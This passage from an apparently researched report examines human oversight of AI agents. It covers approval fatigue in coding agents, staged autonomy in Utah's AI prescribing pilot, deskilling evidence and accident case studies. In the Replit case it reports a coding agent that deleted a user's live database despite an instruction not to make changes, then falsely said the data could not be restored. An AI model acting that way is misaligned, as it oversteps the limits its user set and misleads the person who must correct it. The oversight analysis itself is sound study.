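| Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

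According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the permission prompts they received but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

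Anthropic also sampled about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. About 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. An AI model classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true involvement figures are probably lower.

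### Learned trust or lost attention

Anthropic suggests that these habits arise because experienced users have learned when to step in and no longer need to approve every action. The habits could also reflect what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

The rise in interruptions is the main evidence that users learn, but it is weaker than it looks. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad command before it runs. Once that user turns approvals off, they have to interrupt the agent to object, so interruptions can rise even if people object no more often. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In 32% of cases the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical context, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for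 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten, and they may take on harder work.

The 97% approval rate is ambiguous too. If five of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, users who refuse 30 may have caught all five or none. The plan rejections suggest that people still read some of what the agent shows them, though they may reject a plan because they changed their minds about what to build.

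The 13.6% catch rate for human review comes from an attention test that a research vendor ran for Anthropic on 1,053 paid professionals. During a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is better evidence of lost attention than the approval rate, because every tester saw a request that they should have refused. But they were in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to be careful. Some of the decline may also have come from differences between people, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. The experiment compares early and late prompts in a session, whereas the usage study compares new and experienced users. The two explanations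 could both be right, because people may learn over several months which tasks need watching and still stop reading prompts late in a session.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Human testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6% and still let 110 commands through. Human approval of this kind adds very little to a check that good. Anthropic, which was promoting the check, made it the default for many users in August 2026 but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense only if these reviews are rare enough for people to give them proper attention.

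Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and the sample left out everything the safety system had missed, so the difference may not be due to the check.

A better test would follow the same users for months and occasionally show them a harmless imitation of a dangerous command in their own projects. Users who have learned when to trust the agent should spend less time on safe requests but still catch the dangerous ones, while users who have stopped checking should catch fewer dangers, both obvious and subtle. The developer would also need to record whether each action that users interrupted was a mistake.

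Some users trust agents selectively. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automated check for all his own code but reviews the agent's comments himself when it assesses a colleague's work. One engineer in a customer story can't show how common this is. Usage logs will also become harder to interpret, because a user who runs the agent without approvals may now just be accepting the default.

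### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which the company Nolla Health can use AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The pilot loosens oversight on a schedule, whereas users of coding agents can loosen theirs whenever they like. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. This is an example of graduated autonomy, which official guidance also recommends. An agent gets more freedom in steps, each of which depends on its record and can be reversed.

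| Patients | What the physician does | What the review can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | Prevent an error |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Correct an error after the fact |
| From then on | Checks a weekly sample | Reveal a pattern of errors |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This limits the harm from a wrong choice at every stage, including the last, when most patients get no individual review. Some risk remains because someone who treats another skin condition as acne may delay the care they need.

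The state also settled part of the accountability question in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the service and bars it from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical or medical harm. The agreement lasts 12 months and isn't a state endorsement of the technology. Changes to the safety protocol need the written consent of all parties, so the company can't shorten the supervised stages on its own.

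It is less clear how courts would divide the blame between a company, its AI and a supervising physician. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law professor Michelle Mello says that courts haven't worked out liability for such systems, mostly because nobody has asked them to. She also warns of scope creep, where approving one limited use soon leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone intended. Utah has already allowed another company to renew some psychiatric medications.

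### How rare an error the schedule could detect

A clean record over 500 patients sounds reassuring, but it can't rule out rare errors. If each prescription has the same chance *p* of a serious error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in *n* prescriptions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table assumes that the physician recognises every error.

| True error rate | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 patients |
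|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The stage that can prevent errors will therefore probably miss any problem that affects fewer than about one patient in 100. Even all 500 reviews are more likely than not to miss an error that affects one patient in 1,000.

The same formula gives the highest error rate that is still plausible when no errors have been recorded. At 95% confidence, this is about 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of patients, or 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients without a recorded error, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the physician recognises only half of the errors, the limit after 500 patients doubles to 1.2%. Missing that many is a real possibility, because people in experiments often accept a machine's wrong advice.

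Weekly samples add evidence slowly. If the physician checked 20 patients a week, it would take almost two and a half years to raise the total checked from 500 to 3,000, but the agreement lasts only one year. If the service grew to 1,000 patients a week and one of them got a dangerous prescription, a random sample of 20 would have a 2% chance of including that patient. Reports from patients and pharmacists would probably reveal such an error sooner, so they matter more as the service grows.

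For acne creams, 500 supervised patients may well be enough, because most errors would do little harm and patients can stop the treatment. But 500 would be far too few for a medicine that could kill one patient in 1,000 if the AI overlooked an interaction. A trial of that size would also be far too small for a grid agent whose most dangerous errors might appear once in 100,000 actions. Longer trials are often impractical in such cases, so the company has to rely on limits, simulations and ways to undo the agent's actions.

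Physicians review more cases in Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors in all 1,250, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about one in 417. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug. Counting by class is much safer, because an AI that handles blood-pressure drugs well could have a good overall record and still make mistakes with antidepressants.

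A schedule for giving an AI more freedom needs a pass mark as well as a number of cases. DevStyler, a technology news site, reports that the psychiatric pilot requires the AI to agree with physicians in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and 99% of the next 1,000. An AI that disagrees with physicians in 2% of cases has about a 44% chance of passing the first stage by luck, but only about a 1% chance of passing the second. The larger sample is therefore much better at screening out such an AI. An agreement rate counts a trivial difference in dosage the same as a dangerous one, so an AI could pass with up to ten dangerous disagreements in 1,000. A separate rule that any dangerous error returns the AI to the previous stage would fix this.

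All these calculations assume that the AI stays the same. Restarting the full count after every small update would be excessive, but a change that could affect which patients get which drug warrants another supervised stage.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Moving an agent back a stage works only if people can still do the job. Evidence of skill loss in real workplaces is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians did worse without AI after getting used to it.

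During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot these growths. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

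| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the earlier rate had continued, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

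But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and they had no group of similar doctors who never used it. The mix of patients may have changed, or the rate may have varied with the season or followed a trend unrelated to AI. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who urges caution about blaming AI alone for the decline.

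A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is related to but not the same as the adenoma rate.

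| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the periods before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval overlaps with the Polish one, so both studies are compatible with a moderate loss of skill, but the Norwegian result makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate less likely. The Norwegian result is also an average over only six doctors. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5% while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, so differences in patients or chance may account for much of the change in any one doctor's rate.

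Learning with AI from the start might even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later had better results. They studied only six doctors, too few to settle the matter, but the finding is a reason to doubt that AI always prevents newcomers from learning a job.

Colonoscopy is also a mild test of skill loss, because the doctors still moved the camera and watched the screen themselves many times a month. An engineer whose agent reroutes power without asking gets no practice at making that decision, so grid engineers could lose more skill than the doctors did.

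### Whether a plant could run by hand

Operators of industrial plants aren't confident they could work for long without automation. In 2026, the SANS Institute, which sells cyber-security training, asked 696 practitioners whether their critical operations could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that 15% said they were fully capable and 34% partially capable, while 40% didn't know.

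The 15% are respondents who believe they could do it, and the true share could be higher or lower. If every plant in the "don't know" group turned out to be fully capable, the total would be 55%. But as Jason Christopher, who wrote the report, says, "an untested assumption is not a capability," and someone who doesn't know whether a fallback works can't safely plan around it.

Security executives were more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised the company's office IT. Of these, 38% expected it to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% temporarily by hand. The executives and engineers don't necessarily contradict each other. An executive who expects to run the plant by hand for a day can agree with an engineer who doubts it could be done for three, and executives who expect to rely on isolated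 control systems are still counting on automation. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, also points out that SANS didn't publish the number of executives who replied.

Two days is also a lenient test. Among the ransomware incidents in the survey, 31% put a facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. A company that plans to run its plant by hand when an agent fails or is compromised may need enough people for several weeks of shifts. In 68% of cases, respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

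Only 29% of respondents tested their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% had never formally tested them. Executives said that plant managers and frontline operators had to attend 58% of the exercises, compared with 83% for office IT security staff, even though operators would have to turn the valves. Of the companies that tested every year and included control systems in their recovery plans, 46% expected to restore their most important facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. This might mean that testing makes recovery faster, that better-run companies test more, or only that testing makes people confident. We would need measured recovery times to tell which. Hinton cites research by the software company Cohesity in which real recoveries took about twice as long as planned.

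Written plans may be much more common than the ability to carry them out. In 2023, 56% of respondents to a SANS survey had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during an incident. The 2026 question was different, so its lower figure doesn't show a decline. The seven vendors that sponsored the 2026 survey include companies that sell industrial security tools, which is another reason for a plant to run its own test rather than rely on the results. It could switch off one automated function during a quiet period, with a safe way to restore it, and record how long the shift can cope.

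### How much control workers want to keep

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks. They also rated how much human involvement they wanted on a five-level scale, from the AI doing everything to the person being essential. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common preference in 45.2% of the occupations. Workers generally wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary.

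These preferences help companies design jobs, because someone who wants to keep a task is more likely to stay in practice and pay attention. But people may want to keep a task because they enjoy it or fear losing their job, and they may be glad to give up a dull check that prevents accidents. The experts were judging what AI could do in 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then.

People's use of AI can differ from what they say they want. In spring 2026, another Stanford group, the Social and Language Technologies Lab, studied data from roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that people handed over consequential tasks (those that affect others or are hard to undo) in more than half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks. However, the person set the direction in nearly three-quarters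 of conversations, and people usually adapted the result.

The researchers chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome results, so their analysis is more independent than a company's own. But they saw only categories that Claude had assigned, and nobody could read the conversations to check those categories. The data cover people who had already chosen to use Claude. They often asked for legal or financial guidance, which leaves the final step to them, whereas an agent that switches a power line takes that step itself.

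Neither the survey nor the usage data includes the people whom such decisions affect, such as the residents of a district that loses power.

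## Accidents where people or machines held control

Disasters are too rare to appear in most usage logs and surveys, so much of the evidence about them comes from investigations of single accidents. We compare six well-known cases by who had the authority to act, how long they had, what they could see, and whether more human control would have helped.

| Case | System | Who could have intervened | Time available |
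|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Fixed rules | The duty officer, who could call the warning false | About 8 to 15 minutes |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Fixed rules | Control-room operators | About an hour |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Fixed rules | The firm's staff | 45 minutes, at a cost of about $10 million each |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Fixed rules | The pilots | Minutes |
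| Replit, 2025 | Agent built on a language model | The user, but only beforehand | Almost none |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Targeting software that also draws on language models | US military personnel | Not public |

In four of the six cases, the software followed fixed rules. These cases are therefore better evidence about human supervisors than about learning agents.

### The officer who called a warning false

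Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that monitored Soviet early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the US had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. According to Chatham House, a British foreign-affairs institute, Petrov's job was to check such warnings and report his assessment to headquarters. Headquarters reported to the general staff, who would consult the Soviet leader about retaliation. Petrov couldn't launch missiles, but he could tell his superiors that a warning was false.

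The readings from other satellites agreed with the first, and the console gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The rating made Petrov suspicious, because the system shouldn't have been able to reach it under those conditions. Bad weather prevented a visual check, and he had no radar evidence of an attack. He also doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, but he reported a false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors, at an angle that occurs near the autumn equinox.

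Human control helped, but it's hard to tell how much. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the general staff automatically. Chatham House notes that the Soviet Union probably planned to launch its missiles only once it was under attack, not on a warning alone. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, he would have brought the country closer to war but might not have started one.

The outcome also depended on who was on duty. Petrov, who was covering for a sick colleague, was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer. Chatham House suggests that another officer might have examined the data less critically. A rule that a person must check every warning wouldn't have guaranteed that the person knew the system as well as Petrov did. The later technical changes depended less on luck. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently began using another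 satellite to watch the US missile fields from a second angle, so that reflections couldn't affect both views at once.

### Operators who didn't know their alarms had failed

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the US and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority and, under industry rules, the duty to cut off some customers to protect the rest of the system. They didn't, because for most of the afternoon they didn't realise their grid was in trouble.

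The alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. FirstEnergy hadn't set it up to report its own failure, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean all was well. The server that ran the alarms failed at 14:41. The stalled program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The company's IT staff received automatic messages about both failures and restarted the main server at 15:08. The alarms still weren't working, but the IT staff thought they had solved the problem and didn't check with the control room.

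Three major lines hit overgrown trees and shut down at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, although none was carrying more power than its limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a line that had briefly shut down, and again at 15:19, when a FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem. A nuclear plant called three times between 15:35 and 15:46 to report unstable voltage. The operators trusted their silent alarms over these calls, showing the automation bias that researchers find in experiments.

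At 16:05:57, another major line shut down, and after that nobody could have stopped the blackout from spreading. It eventually interrupted 61,800 megawatts. The investigators concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the line shut down could have prevented the spread. Their model suggests that a cut of up to 1,000 megawatts would have been enough before 15:41.

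Even with working alarms, the operators might have struggled to cut demand in time. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and it had never trained its operators for emergencies in a simulator. Around 15:45, the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, which left only 20 minutes to act. More human control wouldn't have helped, because people already had full control of the decision. An alarm that reported its own failure might have helped, as might an automatic rule, already used by some other utilities, that cut demand when voltage fell too low.

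### A trading firm without a rule for disconnecting

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated trading on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. Before the accident, a technician installed a new version on seven of eight servers but missed the last. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that signaled to this program when an order was complete, and nobody had retested it. The new version reused a setting that had once activated the old program, so orders with that setting started it on the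 eighth server. The old program then kept trading without checking how much it had already bought or sold. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when an internal system sent 97 emails that named the error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

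The staff had the authority to disconnect the system, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so. The staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too.

Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. Had they built up at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. No person could have reacted that quickly, but an automatic limit could have stopped the trading. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. A second technician could also have prevented the accident by checking the installation before the market opened, when there was no time pressure. Human control would have been most useful at that stage, and an automatic limit after the market opened.

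### Pilots who could switch the system off

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed a total of 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS followed fixed rules and used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time.

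The pilots had the authority to overrule MCAS. They could counter each push with switches on the control column, or turn off the motor that MCAS used. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual before the first crash, so the Lion Air crew didn't know it existed. They faced several warnings at once, none of which identified MCAS as the cause. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond had contributed to the crash. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in official guidance.

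The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, about 11 minutes after take-off. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had only about six minutes. By then, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and how to stop it, and the crew did turn off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail surface. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the surface by hand to bring the nose back up. They turned the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. Turning off the automation was not enough, because the aircraft was already in danger and the pilots couldn't correct it by hand.

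Better information would have improved the pilots' chances, but a safer design would have depended less on their reactions. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, doesn't act if they disagree strongly, and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly.

### A coding agent that broke an instruction

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin said he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. There was no official investigation, so the evidence is mostly Lemkin's public posts and Replit's response.

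Unlike the software in the four earlier cases, the agent was built on a language model that had learned its behaviour from data. There is no sign that further training changed it while Lemkin was using it. Lemkin had the authority to refuse changes and had done so in advance, but he learned of the deletion only after it had happened. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. It also wrote that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence of the cause because language models can produce plausible explanations that have little to do with why they acted.

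More human control would probably have helped if the software had enforced it, because a required approval for deletions would have given Lemkin a chance to stop this one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Separating them protects users better than an approval step, because it works even if they have stopped reading the agent's requests.

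### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an air strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports more than 170 deaths, mostly of students, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites an estimate of 120 children killed. Senior US officials have said the military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and helps plan strikes, to identify its main targets. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show colourful walls and a football pitch at the site, which US intelligence had classified as military years earlier.

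The US hadn't publicly accepted responsibility by late September, but press reports strongly suggest that it carried out the strike. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that a US official and a person familiar with the targeting had confirmed this as the initial finding of a Pentagon investigation. They attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error.

Later reports give two explanations for why nobody corrected the error. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays US coverage, says an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. It adds that some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school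 strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the targeting platform did contain alerts, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

Both explanations may be partly true, since the software could have warned that a file was old without knowing that the building was now a school. But the remedies differ. If the staff saw no warning, they needed better information. If they saw one and ignored it, they needed either time to act on it or a rule that stopped the strike until someone had done so.

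A Palantir spokesperson said the company wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude, which the military used through Maven, apparently didn't play a decisive role in the choice of target. Amnesty International USA quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude", whether or not the military had used Claude in the strike.

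The full findings on the Iran school strike were still unpublished in late September, and press reports relied on unnamed US officials. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. A Senate committee voted to restrict the defence secretary's travel budget until he released the results. Without the findings, the public doesn't know who approved the target, what they saw or how long they had to decide.

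Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that isn't enough to determine how much time people had to check each one. One person working for 24 hours would have had 86 seconds per target, while 100 people sharing the work could have spent more than two hours on each. People could also have done some of the checking before the war, since the school was in a fixed place and the US and Israel chose when to begin.

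Another approval would have helped only if the extra person had newer information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old satellite images with current ones. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Requiring a recent image before anyone approves a target would address this directly, though it would slow targeting.

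### Refusing an action and knowing when to stop

Petrov had only a few minutes, but he had reasons to doubt the warning. He knew how the satellites could fail and noticed that other evidence was missing. His job also allowed him to report that the machine was wrong. Someone who approves a target from an outdated file may have just as much authority to refuse it, but nothing in the file gives them a reason to. The contrast supports Neely's view that approvers need independent information. They also need an employer who accepts that some refusals will turn out to be mistaken.

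At FirstEnergy and Knight, the danger grew while staff tried to work out what was wrong. Both companies had people with the authority to intervene, but neither had told them clearly when to do so. The trigger could have been a failed alarm system or low voltage at FirstEnergy, and a breach of the $2 million limit at Knight.

Automatic triggers sometimes act when they shouldn't, and people should decide beforehand how often that is acceptable. A rule that cut 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have done so needlessly about 40 times before it interrupted as much demand as the 2003 blackout did. This comparison understates the rule's benefit, because operators could usually restore power after a needless cut much sooner than the four days some areas waited in 2003. But the same districts might lose power each time, so a body with authority over that risk should approve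 the rule.

Stopping a system can also be dangerous, as the Ethiopian crew found. At 15:42, FirstEnergy's operators decided against a full restart of their control system because it would have left them with even less information during an emergency. Their decision was reasonable given what they knew, although only a full restart could have repaired the alarms. Companies therefore have to test both whether the stop button works and what happens after the system stops.

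### Hindsight, averted disasters and blame

It's easy to see which warnings mattered once we know how an accident ended. The phone calls to FirstEnergy were mixed with routine business at the time, though they look like obvious clues in a timeline of the blackout. Even the utility that reported the first problem later dismissed some of its own readings as a "fluke". The SEC's order doesn't give the number of harmless emails Knight's staff received alongside the 97 that mattered.

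Hindsight can also make a decision look better than it was. If an attack had been under way in 1983, people might remember Petrov as the officer who ignored five missiles, even though his evidence and reasoning would have been the same. A company that wants to learn from such a decision should ask whether it was sensible given what the person knew.

Accident reports also leave out most of the disasters that people or machines prevent. Suppose an agent makes 100 dangerous errors and its supervisors catch 90. Investigators will study the ten that caused accidents, all of which the supervisors missed. Someone who reads only those reports can't tell whether the supervisors usually catch such errors or almost never do. The reports have the same gap for automatic protection, because few people investigate a safety switch that worked.

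The day before the Lion Air 737 MAX crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, turned off the motor and landed safely. They didn't record everything that had happened, so the next crew didn't learn what had worked. The public knows about the harm averted in the UK AI Security Institute's test because the institute published a report, but many organisations have little reason to publicise their near misses.

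Investigators can also put too much blame on the last person involved, which is Elish's concern about moral crumple zones. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation, calls FirstEnergy's operators "complicit" because they didn't notice for more than 90 minutes that the alarms had failed. The operators did miss important clues, but the joint US-Canadian investigators also blamed poor planning, untrimmed trees and weak support from regional grid organisations, none of which the operators on shift could have fixed that afternoon. Petrov believed that investigators tried to make him a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit the satellite system was flawed.

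Blaming the machine can be just as misleading. If the reports about Minab are right, people chose to rely on old intelligence and kept the analyst's correction where others were unlikely to find it. Calling the strike an AI failure would distract from those decisions. But the software also made it easy to plan strikes quickly without checking the data, and blaming only people could distract from that.

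Even a correct account of one accident can lead to a repair that is too narrow. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC found that it hadn't considered whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Ten months later, another of its systems sent erroneous orders. Companies can reduce this problem by recording near misses and successful interventions as well as accidents, so that they can see which weaknesses recur and how often supervisors catch them.

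## What laws and official guidance require

Few laws or regulations reserve a particular decision for a person. Most require only that someone can understand a system and step in, and some of the most detailed official advice is voluntary. The table shows the rules and guidance as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Addressed to | Binding? | Role it gives people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Ability to intervene |
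| Allied guidance on operational technology | Infrastructure operators | No | Approval of most active control by AI |
| Allied guidance on AI agents | Developers, vendors and operators | No | Approval of high-impact actions |
| Singapore Consensus, Principle 10 | Developers and deployers | No | Decisions at chosen points |
| US law on changes to medical devices | Manufacturers | Yes | Regulator's approval of planned changes |
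| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | US military | Within the department | "Appropriate" judgement over the use of force |
| Statements on nuclear weapons | The governments that made them | Politically | Control of decisions to use them |
| UK proposal of November 2026 | Governments | No | Control of AI in general |

### The power to step in under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

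The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

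Article 14 therefore calls for a human on the loop. It requires human confirmation before an action in only one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

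A grid company could comply with Article 14 while letting an agent choose which districts to reconnect first after a blackout, as long as an engineer can understand the agent, reverse its choices and stop it. The article also doesn't require people to choose the agent's objective, so the company's board wouldn't have to decide whether the agent should minimise the average wait or the longest one.

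The requirement for a safe state is one of the article's more useful details, because turning a system off can leave people unable to take control. The Ethiopian Airlines crew could turn off the motor that MCAS used, but they couldn't then correct the aircraft by hand. The provider of a grid agent would have to plan what takes over when an engineer presses the stop button. Awareness of automation bias is a much weaker protection. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, but most silent defects still got through.

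Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the deployers' duties too light. In their reading, providers must specify oversight measures, but deployers don't have to implement them. Deployers only have to monitor the system and suspend it if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights.

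Under the EU AI Act, the provider's instructions must describe the human oversight measures, and deployers must follow those instructions. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the measures, which suggests that lawmakers expected deployers to do that organising. But if the only instruction is to "ensure adequate supervision", the deployer has very little to implement.

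### Which infrastructure agents count as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes using AI as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Whether Article 14 applies to a grid agent therefore depends largely on what counts as a "safety component".

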